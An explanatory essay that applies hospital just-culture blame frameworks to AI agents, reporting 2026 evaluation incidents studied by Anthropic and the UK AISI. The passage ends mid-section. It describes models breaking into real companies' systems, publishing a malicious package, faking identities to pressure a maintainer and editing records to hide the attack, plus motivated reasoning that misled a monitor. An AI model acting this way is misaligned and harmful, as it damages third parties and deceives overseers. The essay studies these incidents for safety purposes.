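# Assigning blame for harm done by autonomous AI: what hospital incident analysis can and cannot settle

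## How hospitals separate system failure, error and recklessness

Just culture is the practice, in hospitals and other hazardous workplaces, of responding to how a person acted rather than to how bad the outcome was. Airlines used it before hospitals did. A hospital that follows it assumes that most harm to patients is system failure, meaning that it arises mainly from design, staffing, tools or procedures rather than from one person's conduct. Managers sort the remaining individual conduct into human error, at-risk behaviour and reckless behaviour, and respond to each differently.

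AI agents raise a similar sorting problem. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out tasks with little step-by-step direction. When an agent does damage, the company that trained the model, the company that deployed it, and the person who should have been watching may all have contributed. Hospitals have worked on their version of this problem for more than twenty-five years and have documented their methods in some detail.

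### Active failures and latent conditions

Most of the theory comes from James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester. *Human error* (Reason, 2000), published in the British Medical Journal, contrasts two ways of looking at a mishap. Managers who take the person approach look for forgetful, careless or negligent staff, and respond with retraining, warning posters, extra procedures and discipline. Those who take the system approach expect errors even in the best organisations, and ask how and why the defences failed. Reason granted that blaming individuals is emotionally satisfying, legally convenient (at least in Britain), and useful to managers who want to keep the institution from being held responsible.

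In describing the system approach, Reason distinguished active failures from latent conditions. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the patient, such as slips, lapses, mistakes and breaches of procedure. Their effects are immediate and usually short-lived. A latent condition is a weakness built into a system earlier, which does harm only when other things go wrong. Latent conditions come from the decisions of designers, builders, procedure writers and senior managers, and they may lie dormant for years. Some, such as understaffing, fatigue and poor equipment, lead to errors on the ward. Others leave lasting gaps in the defences, such as an alarm that nobody trusts or a procedure that nobody can follow. Reason noted that the decisions behind latent conditions may be mistaken but need not be, so a latent condition alone is not evidence that a designer or manager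 did wrong.

Reason pictured the defences as slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice (an alarm, a lock, a check by a second person) has holes that keep opening, closing and moving. Patients usually come to harm only when the holes in many slices line up for a moment. Reason argued that virtually every unsafe act has causes earlier in time and higher in the organisation. At Chernobyl the operators broke plant procedures and switched off one safety system after another, and an investigator who takes the person approach could end the inquiry there, without looking for those causes.

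The rest of the method depends on two of Reason's observations. The first is that the same circumstances tend to provoke similar errors whoever is on duty, so replacing the person often changes nothing. The second is that about 90% of quality lapses in aircraft maintenance, which Reason thought close to medical practice, turned out to be blameless. But in an earlier book chapter, *Engineering a Safety Culture* (1997), Reason called a no-blame culture "neither feasible nor desirable". A small share of unsafe acts, such as sabotage or working under the influence of drugs, deserve sanctions, and Reason expected a blanket amnesty to lose credibility with the workforce.

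### The culpability questions

Reason drew up a decision tree to find that small share. A reviewer answers its questions in sequence to reach a provisional verdict on an act. Safety bodies in several industries still use versions of it. Traficom, the Finnish transport agency, derived its *Decision making chart* from Reason's tree, and Network Rail's *A guide to using the fair culture flowchart*, written for Britain's railways, has the same steps.

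1. Did the person intend the act, and did they intend the harm? Someone who meant to do harm is a matter for other authorities. Traficom's reviewers also check for prohibited substances, and for an illness that might explain their use.
2. Did the person knowingly break a safe procedure? If so, the reviewer looks at the procedure itself. Where staff could find it, understand it and actually follow it, Traficom's label is a "possibly reckless violation". Where they could not, the label is a system-induced violation.
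3. Could a different person, equally motivated, competent and qualified, have made the same error in similar circumstances? This is the substitution test, and in the version that Vietnam Airlines gives, the person's peers answer it. A yes means that the person is probably blameless. After a no, the reviewer looks for gaps in training, selection or experience, and considers negligence only if there are none.
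4. Has the person committed unsafe acts before? A history does not establish guilt. Vietnam Airlines treats it as a sign that the person may need more training or counselling.

Much of the tree concerns the organisation. If someone broke a procedure, the next step is to examine the procedure, and if they fail the substitution test, it is to examine their training. Traficom's labels are also hedged ("possible negligent error"), which is appropriate because a manager can use the tree only to decide whether someone has a case to answer. The finding is left to a later hearing.

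### Marx's categories, and how they changed

Reason's tree sorts acts by how they came about. The terms hospitals now use for the resulting categories come largely from David Marx, an engineer and lawyer who moved from aviation safety into medicine. His primer for hospital executives, *Patient Safety and the "Just Culture"* (Marx 2001), starts from the problem of underreporting. Lucian Leape of Harvard had told Congress that hospital reporting systems picked up only 2 to 3% of major errors, because people who expect punishment report only what they cannot conceal. Marx wanted a disciplinary line that would let staff report errors without excusing all conduct.

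The primer has four categories of conduct, which Marx nicknamed the "four evils". They are human error, negligent conduct, reckless conduct and knowing violation of a rule. The categories overlap, as Marx acknowledged, and three worked cases from blood transfusion show how much. In the first, a colleague interrupts a technologist on her way to the refrigerator, and she brings back the wrong two units of blood. A computer check catches the mistake. Marx classes this as both human error and negligence, since anyone would expect her to fetch the right blood. In the second, a phlebotomist (who draws blood samples) labels her tubes at the nurses' station instead of at the bedside, because the bright lights annoy the patient. She accidentally picks up and labels a stranger's tube too, and the patient has a bad reaction to the transfusion. This counts as human error, negligence and a knowing violation.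 In the third, a technologist forges a colleague's initials on a safety check to avoid speaking to a supervisor she dislikes. The blood is correct and nobody is harmed, but Marx judges her conduct the worst of the three.

Marx used the cases to compare three grounds for discipline. The first was the outcome, and Marx's example was a Dallas hospital that, until shortly before 2001, gave nurses points for medication errors. A nurse with more than 55 points could be dismissed, and a patient's death was worth 70. A well-meaning nurse could therefore be dismissed because a patient died, while an intoxicated nurse who was lucky could stay below 20 points. Psychologists call this severity bias, the tendency to blame a person more when the result is worse.

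Disciplining people for breaking rules works better, but it treats the phlebotomist the same as the forger. It also punishes common behavior. One American airline found that more than half of its maintenance mishaps involved a knowing violation of company policy, and most of these violations were habits that the workforce did not know were dangerous. Marx preferred to discipline people who knowingly take a significant and unjustifiable risk.

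By the time of PSNet's *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007), at-risk behaviour had replaced negligence and knowing violation on the list. The new category removes most of the overlap. Negligence had covered both unintended slips, such as the wrong trip to the refrigerator, and shortcuts that people choose to take. Knowing violation had covered both the phlebotomist's kindness and the forgery. Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMP on Just Culture* (2021) records that Marx added two categories at the top of the list in 2019: knowingly causing harm, which is sometimes justified, and purposely causing harm, which never is. Everyday hospital guidance mostly keeps to the three categories from 2007.

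| Behaviour | What the person knew | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Human error | Made no choice to err: an unintended slip, lapse or mistake | Support the person and repair the system |
| At-risk behaviour | Chose a shortcut, but did not recognise the risk or wrongly thought it justified | Coach the person and remove the reasons for the shortcut |
| Reckless behaviour | Consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Sanction, from a reprimand to dismissal |

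Hospitals have the most trouble telling at-risk behaviour from reckless behaviour. The clearest account of the difference is ECRI's *The Differences Between Human Error, At-Risk Behavior, and Reckless Behavior Are Key*, an article from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American body that works to prevent drug errors. In the institute's view, managers should ask whether the person disregarded a known risk, whereas many hospital policies treat every knowing breach of a rule as reckless. People who behave recklessly see the danger, know that their colleagues do not act this way, and usually put their own convenience first. At-risk shortcuts are typically common among colleagues, and those who take them typically see no danger and are often trying to help a patient or keep up with the work. Coaching here means a non-disciplinary conversation about a risk that the person has stopped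 seeing. Repeating the rule does not count as coaching, because the person usually knows it already.

Marx's examples show that the line between at-risk and reckless behaviour depends on local habit. In 2007 Marx put surgeons' compliance with hand-hygiene standards on ward rounds at close to 50%. Not complying is normal inside the hospital, though it looks reckless to an outsider. Nobody loses privileges over it, and a surgeon who doesn't comply would easily pass a substitution test. Marx thought a hospital could declare some omission reckless, such as skipping the pause before surgery in which the team confirms that it has the right patient. But if the hospital then ignores breaches, the omission becomes at-risk again.

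An awkward feature of the method is that the more common a dangerous shortcut becomes, the less any one person answers for it. Defenders of just culture accept this and hold the organisation responsible for letting the shortcut become common. Marx divided responsibility for harm in general the same way, with the surgeon answering for the quality of their choices and the organisation for the injury to the patient.

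### One tenfold dose in three versions

In a hypothetical case, a doctor orders 500 units of a blood thinner. The ward stocks the drug in two strengths, 100 and 1,000 units per millilitre, and the nurse injects five millilitres of the stronger one. The patient receives 5,000 units and bleeds badly.

Suppose first that the nurse confused the vials. The ward has no barcode scanner. She read the label but saw what she expected to see. The vials are the same size, have the same cap colour and sit side by side in one drawer, and a colleague had interrupted her a minute earlier. A reviewer who asks Reason's questions finds no intent and no broken procedure, and two other nurses on the ward admit that they have nearly made the same mistake. The reviewer therefore classes it as human error, and the hospital supports her and takes no action against her, whatever happened to the patient. Almost all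 the other causes are system failures: the hospital bought lookalike vials, stored them together, and had no check between the drawer and the patient.

Now suppose the ward has a scanner and a rule that nurses must scan every vial. A scan would have caught the mistake, but the scanner fails on about one vial in three, the spare is on another floor, and everyone on the shift has learned to press "unable to scan" and carry on. The nurse pressed it too. This time she knowingly broke a procedure, so the reviewer has to ask whether anyone could follow it, and with that scanner they barely could. She passes the substitution test, since her colleagues made the same choice that night. Her conduct is at-risk behaviour, and the response is coaching. The nurse in the next bay, who skipped the same scan but happened to pick up the right vial, should get the same coaching.

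The larger job falls to the hospital, which has to replace the scanner, find out why nobody acted on months of "unable to scan" entries, and stop praising nurses for finishing the drug round early. ECRI's article lists failing scanners among the ordinary faults that staff work around every day.

In the last version, the scanner works. It sounds an alarm and shows that the dose is ten times the order. The nurse reads the message, understands it, and overrides it because going back to the drug room would take up part of her break. Other nurses on the ward stop at that alarm. She saw a substantial risk and had no justification for taking it, so her conduct was reckless and the hospital may discipline her. The system also contributed, because the software let one person dismiss a tenfold warning with a single key and no second signature. ECRI's article recommends considering redesign after reckless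 acts too.

The same override would be at-risk behaviour, though, if the alarm sounded forty times a shift, nearly always for nothing, and the nurses routinely dismissed it without reading it. Patient Safety Solutions describes similar cases, in which reviewers first judged a person reckless for turning down an alarm and later found that many people on the unit did the same.

*Why Accountability Sharing in Health Care Organizational Cultures Means Patients Are Probably Safer* (Eng and Schweikart, 2020) describes a patient's death in Tennessee after a nurse went to a dispensing cabinet for a sedative. She used the override, selected the first drug on the screen, dismissed five pop-up warnings and injected a paralysing agent. Under just culture, this may be a simple error followed by habits that the workplace had taught her, since she would count as reckless only if she was aware of the risk.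 A prosecutor can read the same events as a series of choices with foreseeable results, like those of a driver who texts. Both readings accept the cabinet's record of what she pressed but differ on what she had in mind at the time.

### Learning reviews and conduct reviews

Hospitals use two separate inquiries. A learning review looks for the causes of an incident, and a conduct review judges an individual if there is reason to. The main argument for separating them is that it encourages candour. Reason examined two successful aviation reporting schemes and found that pilots were willing to report partly because the people who collected reports were separate from those who could punish them.

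A learning review is commonly called a root cause analysis, a structured process of working back from an incident to the conditions that produced it. Some specialists now object to the name, including Vincent, Adams and colleagues (2024). Their *Systems Analysis of Clinical Incidents* sets out the current edition of the London Protocol, an incident analysis method that developed from Reason's model and is used in many countries. They avoid the term because it implies one or a few root causes, whereas reviewers typically find a chain of events and many factors in unexpected combinations. They also think the term wrongly directs reviewers to the past. Once the family has an explanation, they want reviewers to look ahead and use the incident to learn about the system.

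A review under the protocol begins with a chronology, which the team assembles from records, interviews and visits to the place where the care happened. The team then identifies "care management problems", a deliberately neutral term that replaces "error", and notes what went well. Next it examines the defences that should have caught each problem. The step that matters most to Vincent and colleagues comes after that, when the team lists the contributory factors behind each problem at eight levels:

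- the patient
- the individual member of staff
- the task
- the team
- the working environment
- information systems and technology
- the management and culture of the organisation
- the institutional context, including finance and regulation

In the skipped-scan case, the tenfold dose would be the care management problem and the scanner the failed defence. The contributory factors would range from an interrupted nurse to a purchasing decision made years before. *From Blame to Learning* (De Micco, Di Palma and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of analysis in Tuscany, where reviewers of a cluster of prescribing errors found that the major causes were badly designed prescribing software and poor communication at handover.

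Vincent and colleagues insist that the review stay separate from discipline. They write that blame may sometimes be appropriate but should never be the starting point, and that if a team finds conduct that looks culpable, someone else should deal with it through another process.

NHS England's *Patient Safety Incident Response Framework*, first issued in 2022 and mandatory for services under the NHS standard contract, makes the same separation a national rule in England. Reviews under the framework "explicitly exclude activities that apportion blame or determine culpability", and they also exclude any finding on whether the harm was preventable or what caused a death. Those questions go to coroners, the police, employers and professional regulators, whose inquiries hospitals must treat "entirely separately" from the learning review. Some deaths always require a new investigation, but for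 other incidents, a hospital that already understands the contributing factors and has improvement work under way may just record the event and talk to the people affected. Whether reviews of this kind make patients safer is disputed.

NHS England published its *Being fair tool* in May 2025 to help managers assess the conduct of individual staff. It replaced the 2018 *A just culture guide*, which had replaced an earlier decision tree built around Reason's work. Managers may use the new tool only if a learning review has started and has raised a concern about someone's conduct or fitness to practise. A patient-safety specialist and a workforce specialist must apply it together.

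The questions are recognisably Reason's, but the substitution test now comes first. If comparable staff would have acted the same way, the case normally goes back to the learning review, and managers continue only if they still suspect recklessness, wilful neglect or malice. Managers who continue ask whether an accepted and workable protocol applied, whether anything suggests recklessness or deliberate harm, whether illness or substance use played a part, and whether there were mitigating circumstances. The tool has no question about past errors. Moving the question of intent from first place to the middle changes the presumption, because a manager has to rule out the ordinary explanation, that comparable staff would have done the same, before considering what was wrong with the individual.

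The two processes are less separate than the framework's wording suggests. In the *Being fair tool*, the manager relies on the learning review's findings both to compare the nurse with peers in the substitution test and to decide whether the protocols were workable. So the review is not allowed to determine culpability, but it supplies much of the evidence that someone else uses to do so. This is probably unavoidable, because nobody can judge a choice fairly without knowing the conditions in which the person made it. The judgment of the nurse's conduct therefore can't be more reliable than the review's account of what caused the harm.

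### AI agents and the parties behind them

An AI agent runs on a model, a very large program that gets its abilities from training. The developer feeds the model enormous amounts of text and other data and adjusts billions of internal numbers until the outputs improve. Further rounds of training reward the conduct the developer wants. Most of the resulting tendencies are learned behaviours, meaning that the model acquired them in training and nobody wrote them as instructions. A learned behaviour may be useful, harmless or dangerous, and the developer may not know it exists.

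The developer is the organisation that trains the model. The deployer is the organisation that puts it to use and decides its permissions and safeguards. The operator is the person or team that runs or supervises the system at the time of the incident. If the hospital in the example lets an agent read drug orders and set the infusion pumps, the developer is an AI company. The hospital is the deployer, since it chose which pumps the agent may control and at what dose a human must confirm. The nurse who watches the pumps that night is the operator. In other arrangements, one company fills all three roles because it trains the model, sells the finished service and runs it.

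Hospital reviewers who investigate incidents to learn from them can already count an AI system among the contributory factors. Vincent and colleagues expanded their contributory factors from seven levels to eight because devices, digital applications and artificial intelligence have changed the working environment. De Micco and colleagues add that when an AI tool gives a wrong diagnosis, the review must also examine how the hospital fitted the tool into clinical work, how it trained the staff, and what anyone did to check the output.

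Conduct review is harder to apply to an AI agent, because Reason's questions presuppose someone with intentions, knowledge of the rules, comparable peers and a personal history. If an agent sets a pump to ten times the ordered dose, its act could be classed as the active failure, as the nurse's was. The agent could equally be classed with the lookalike vials and the broken scanner, as one of the things that other people designed, bought and left in the room.

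## The case for judging the AI model's own conduct

Investigators have already tried to classify AI agents' conduct the way the nurse's was classified. In the summer of 2026, several AI agents broke into real computer systems, or tried to deceive real people, during tests that were supposed to harm nobody. Most of the agents ran on Claude, a family of models from the American company Anthropic. Anthropic at first mainly blamed the test set-up, but six weeks later it described the models themselves as reckless.

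The argument for judging the model is close to Reason's. If several models are put in the same faulty situation and one does far more damage than the others, the situation cannot be the whole explanation. AI investigators can make this comparison by running other models, while hospital investigators have to imagine what another nurse would have done.

### Four break-ins and two verdicts

Anthropic's incidents happened in "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. Developers use the exercises to measure hacking ability, so they switch off the safeguards that normally block attacks. The prompts told the models they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the exercises. The prompts also set no limit on where a model could look.

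- Claude Opus 4.7, in four separate runs, failed to find the text on its fictional target and attacked a real company with almost the same name. In the most aggressive run it downloaded user records and deleted an account.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen outside systems ran the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
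- An unreleased research model lost its target when the exercise shut the machine down on schedule. It searched for the target on the internet and got into a real company's systems, then stopped when it recognised the company's name.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried eight times to give up, but the command for doing so did not work, and it ended up inside a third party's machine.

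Anthropic published the first public account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), on 30 July, before it had found the Opus 4.6 case. The report described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model during a test, and alignment means that a model reliably acts as intended. Anthropic reasoned that the models had been misinformed and had then done what the exercise asked. In hospital terms, this is system failure with some human error, as when the nurse reached for a lookalike vial. Anthropic's one reservation was that the lengths Mythos 5 went to fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever the model believed.

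By 31 August Anthropic had partly changed its position. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security and also to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents*, published on 9 September, called the faults biased reasoning and recklessness and withdrew the July verdict. The company conceded that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

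The recorded actions were the same in July and September. As in the Tennessee case, the dispute was over what explained them. But Anthropic could investigate that question in a way no hospital can, by restarting the model from any point in the incident.

### How Anthropic re-examined the incidents

In July, the researchers relied mainly on the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts. Mythos 5 generally described the internet as a simulation in this text, and the researchers took this to be its belief. In the second assessment, they tested whether it believed this.

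Fresh copies of Mythos 5 were shown the outputs that the original model had received during the incident, one at a time and without the preceding context. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems, whereas the original model's reasoning had clearly treated only 1% as real. So the model was able to recognise the signs, much as a nurse who misread a label may read it correctly the next morning. Some of the gap is defensible, since the original model had been told in its prompt that it was offline and the copies had not. The research model showed a smaller gap, 66% against 31%, for the period when it was testing whether the internet was real.

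The model's answers to follow-up questions are harder to explain by the prompt alone. Anthropic's researchers cut the recording off at many points, inserted a question as if a person had interrupted, and sampled the answers. Soon after Mythos 5 decided to upload the package, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in as many as 88% of its answers. When it published the package, more than a thousand actions later, the figure was close to zero. Evidence that the internet was real had accumulated in between, so a model weighing that evidence should have acknowledged such effects more often.

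The model's answers also varied with the audience. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers to an ordinary question, and in 27% when the researchers described the answer as a private note that no operator would read. When it acknowledged possible harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the acknowledgment 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back only 7% of the time.

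The most informative method was resampling: rerunning a model from a point in a recorded incident, often with altered evidence, to see whether it acts differently. At the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to the upload, the researchers added signs that the system was real. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it carried on stayed at about 45%. It stopped reliably only when they inserted a line stating outright that the machine was live on the public internet. Even then, in 22% of reruns, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

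A reminder of the rules lost much of its effect within three turns. When the researchers told Mythos 5 that anything its task did not name was out of bounds, it stopped at once in 90% of reruns. When three turns had passed since the reminder, it stopped in 40%. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic suspects that a model continues a course of action largely because it has already begun it.

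The same method gave a different result for Opus 4.7. Extra evidence that the target was real made no difference, because the model had already written plainly that it was a real company, but evidence about permission changed what the model did. It acted against the real site in about 69% of unmodified reruns. That fell to about 23% when the site carried a banner saying access was not permitted, and in almost all of those cases the model only read data and changed nothing. With a note from the operator, it fell to zero. Anthropic still called the conduct reckless, because the model almost never checked whether it had permission. Under the hospital definitions, however, the conduct is closer to at-risk behaviour, because the model wrongly treated the risk as justified and stopped when corrected.

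Resampling also cast doubt on how much credit the research model deserved for stopping. Anthropic had found that decision encouraging in July because the model was the newest of the three. But when the researchers reran that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts. The company had credited it for what may have been luck, a favourable version of the severity bias that Marx warned about. The model did much better when the instructions let it end a broken task without penalty. It then did so every time, within four turns of losing its target.

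The last and weakest kind of evidence came from interpretability tools, which are designed to read a model's internal activity directly. One tool Anthropic used translates that activity into paragraphs of text. Mythos 5 described its surroundings as simulated in its reasoning at 234 actions, and at 44 of them the translation described something real. However, these translations can be invented, and a phrase such as "building a justification" may just describe the argument the model is writing. Anthropic treats the results as inconclusive on their own and reported no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading.

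### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident in late July. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of those runs, staff found 19 actions that went beyond the limits of the test and were aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs went out of bounds, compared with one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35.

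In the most serious run, Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a public software project and created fake identities to press the maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the proposal, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no resulting harm. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the exercise look impossible to solve within the rules. AISI did not think this fully explained the conduct, because the model also misbehaved in runs where it had the instructions it needed.

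*Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reported Anthropic's view that the model showed severe overreach and dishonesty. The closest of Marx's transfusion cases to the model's conduct is the forged safety check, which also harmed nobody.

AISI's own researchers re-examined this run in October in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). When a task outgrows the amount of text a model can handle at once, the model routinely writes a summary and continues from it. Like a handover note, the summary can pass on a mistake. Mythos 5's summary had described real people as "personas". The researchers replaced such wording with neutral terms, added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and let the model continue in a simulation from just before it submitted the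 malicious code.

The model continued the attack in every rerun, even with all 16 statements included. Yet when the researchers asked it separately, about four statements were enough for it to answer, more often than not, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. When they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model still continued the attack in 3 of 25 reruns. They note that such an instruction would normally come from the operator and that a summary is an odd place for it, but they were concerned that the instruction ever failed.

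Järviniemi and colleagues also catalogued the reasons Mythos 5 gave for treating the maintainer as fictional, and considered 15 kinds clearly invalid. The most common, in 90% of its answers, was that the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such a file. Another was that the maintainer could not be a stranger because a proper exercise would never require attacking one. All the invalid reasons supported continuing. Mythos 5 gave more of them than less capable Claude models did, so lack of ability probably does not explain them. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and suspect that the motive, if it can be called that, was to finish the task.

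### Putting another model in the same position

To apply Reason's substitution test to an AI model, investigators can either start another model at the moment of decision or give it the whole situation from an earlier point.

Anthropic ran the substitution test with nine models. When rerun from the point where it had committed to its plan, Mythos 5 held back about 23% of the time. The other eight models each held back in more than half of their reruns, and two of them, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, held back every time. On this evidence Mythos 5 fails the test. The research model does better. At the point where it began attacking its target's neighbours, Opus 4.7 and the much newer Opus 5 nearly always went ahead too, and only three of the nine models usually held back. If a nurse's colleagues gave a similar answer, a hospital reviewer would start looking for causes in the ward.

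For the second approach, Anthropic built simulated exercises that could be solved only by doing something off-limits, and counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into someone else's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Mythos 5.1. AISI tested eight models on 100 simulated scenarios and counted attempts to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

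| Model | Severely harmful action (Anthropic) | Attempt to deliver malicious code (Järviniemi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | not tested |
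| Claude Opus 5.5 | not tested | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | not tested | 32% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not tested | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | not tested | 0% |

Mythos 5 is by far the worst in both columns. We can infer little about ordinary use from these rates, because Anthropic's scenarios used an automated auditor that tried to draw out bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often a deployed agent is given an impossible task with unclear permissions.

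A low rate can also make a model look better than it is. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, but Järviniemi and colleagues read its reasoning and found that it mostly held back because of practical obstacles. Opus 5 mostly held back because an attack would be harmful or out of bounds. Just culture would class the two models differently, even though neither did any damage.

The verdict depends heavily on when the substitute takes over. In AISI's replay, which began with the malicious code ready to submit, the substitute continued the attack in 42% of all runs across ten models. In the 100 scenarios, which began after failed attempts at the task but before any attack, most of the models tested rarely or never got as far as delivering one. A relief nurse who takes over with the syringe already drawn up is in a different position from one who starts the shift, and a reviewer could reach either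 verdict by choosing the starting point. The earlier start seems a fairer test of character, because at the later one the substitute inherits another model's bad decisions.

Judging a model against its peers also requires deciding which models count as peers. Rerunning Mythos 5 twenty-five times shows how consistent its behavior is, but not whether other models would do the same, just as asking one nurse the same question twenty-five times doesn't show how other nurses would answer. Other Claude models are a better comparison, but they come from the same developer and likely share some of its models' faults. OpenAI's models are more independent. Of those, GPT-6 Astra had the second-highest rate in AISI's scenarios, although it wrote in 89% of its runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated.

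The newer Claude models may also have known that they were being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, and the later models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot say how much of the improvement comes from better conduct and how much from better detection of tests. Mythos 5 compares poorly with its successors either way, but the comparison would be more informative if the successors had behaved well without suspecting a test.

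### Who assessed the model

Anthropic built Mythos 5, ran the test that went wrong, and then judged the model's conduct. It had something to gain from either verdict. Calling the incidents operational failures protected the reputation of a product it was selling. Calling the model reckless could draw attention away from the people who had left internet access open, and Reason saw hospital managers use individual blame in the same way. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that this summer's incidents all happened in tests that nobody was monitoring.

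The September verdict was less comfortable for Anthropic than the July one. The company published the Mythos 5 transcript and reported a training decision that it now considers a mistake. Its methods still leave room for doubt because Claude models graded most of the outputs and the researchers could not check all of the grading by hand.

AISI, a separate organisation, replayed a different incident and found the same bias towards continuing and the same gap between the model's answers and its actions. This is only a partial check, because AISI was investigating a failure of its own test, exchanged findings with Anthropic during the investigation, and used a Claude model both to simulate the scenarios and to classify the results.

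METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, is the outside investigator for both organisations. Its agreement with Anthropic covers all four incidents and gives it access to transcripts and to staff who may share confidential information. The agreement runs for an initial eight weeks, which the two can extend. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, reported a broader arrangement in October. AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR. No METR findings on either organisation's incidents had come to light by early December 2026, so both verdicts still rest on the work of organisations involved in the events.

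### Whether a model can be reckless

Mythos 5 took a substantial risk that winning an exercise does not justify. The hospital definition of recklessness also requires that the model consciously disregarded the risk, which is harder to show.

Some of the record suggests that Mythos 5 was aware of the risk. Early in its run it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", and in a later rerun it noted that the repository looked real and wrote "proceeding regardless". But in the original incident it went on to conclude that the internet was simulated, and it didn't change its mind. A nurse who had convinced herself that an alarm was false would be showing at-risk behaviour, however poor her reasons. To call her reckless, a reviewer would have to show that she was aware of the risk. Anthropic also described Mythos 5's failure to test whether its surroundings were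 real as "negligent", and negligence doesn't require awareness.

The experiments on awareness also gave mixed results. Mythos 5 gave up its original route when it read one line stating plainly that the machine was live, which suggests that it had been acting on a mistaken belief. In AISI's replay, it attacked despite 16 statements that the maintainer was real and unconnected with the test. The two experiments differ in too many ways to reconcile their results. The first inserted a line into the latest output, while the second edited a summary of past work and used a different target and exercise.

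Asking a model why it acted does not settle the question, because its chain of thought may leave out what drives an action and its later answers change with the wording of the question. Opus 4.7 answered that it had permission in 75% of cases, but when the researchers then asked who had given it, the model conceded every time that it had none. A nurse's account of her own thinking can be self-serving too, but a reviewer can at least assume that she was there. With a model, nobody knows whether the answer draws on whatever produced the original action or is a new and plausible story. A model's written reasoning can also mislead automated monitors. Anthropic tested a monitoring system that reads a model's reasoning and found that it flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, compared with about half when the reasoning was removed.

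A reprimand can work on a nurse because she remembers it and wants to keep her job. For a model, every response to a verdict, whether support, coaching or sanction, comes down to retraining, restricting or withdrawing it. Anthropic would have reason to retrain Mythos 5 even if its conduct had been an honest mistake, and how well retraining worked would not depend on whether the model deserved it. The developer also has to carry out any sanction and bear its cost.

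Defenders of this view can call a model "reckless" without claiming that it has a guilty mind. They can use the word for a measurable disposition: how often a model goes ahead with a harmful act as the evidence of harm gets stronger. A careful model's rate falls early. Mythos 5's stayed at about 45% as the evidence mounted and fell only when someone stated the fact outright. Opus 4.7's did not change with evidence that the target was real, but dropped sharply with evidence that the model lacked permission. These are differences in behaviour under controlled conditions, and they would remain even if the models' reasoning were discarded.

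The disposition also carries over to other situations, as a character trait should. Anthropic gave its models ordinary software tasks that they could not finish without crossing a boundary of their test environment. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in none, and the older Sonnet 4.6 in 70%. Anthropic had also reported milder forms of both faults in earlier models, including one that searched for users' credentials and another that rationalized its own price-fixing. Reason's tree treats such a history as a sign that someone may need training, and training is the remedy for a model.

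This version of the view survives most of the objections, and it is useful in practice. If Anthropic had kept its July verdict, it could have closed the internet connection and stopped there, leaving the same tendency in a model that other people were using. The September verdict gave it a reason to change how it tests and trains its models, even though it searched the training and found no single cause.

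The narrower definition leaves out culpability. An infusion pump that keeps running through its alarms also has a dangerous disposition, and engineers can measure it precisely, but nobody would hold a conduct review for the pump. People would recall it, then ask who designed it, who approved it and who left it connected to a patient.

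## The case for finding causes and leaving blame out

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, would also want to know who designed, approved and connected the pump, but not to blame them. "Blame is the enemy of safety" is one of the lessons of her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2012). In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) applied seven of those lessons to AI and called this one the most crucial. Investigators who follow it ask how the whole system, including managers and regulators, produced the loss.

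Leaving blame out entirely goes further than a just culture, which reserves sanctions for the few people who act recklessly. The argument for it is that blame hides the causes of accidents and keeps people who could report them from speaking up.

### How blame hides causes

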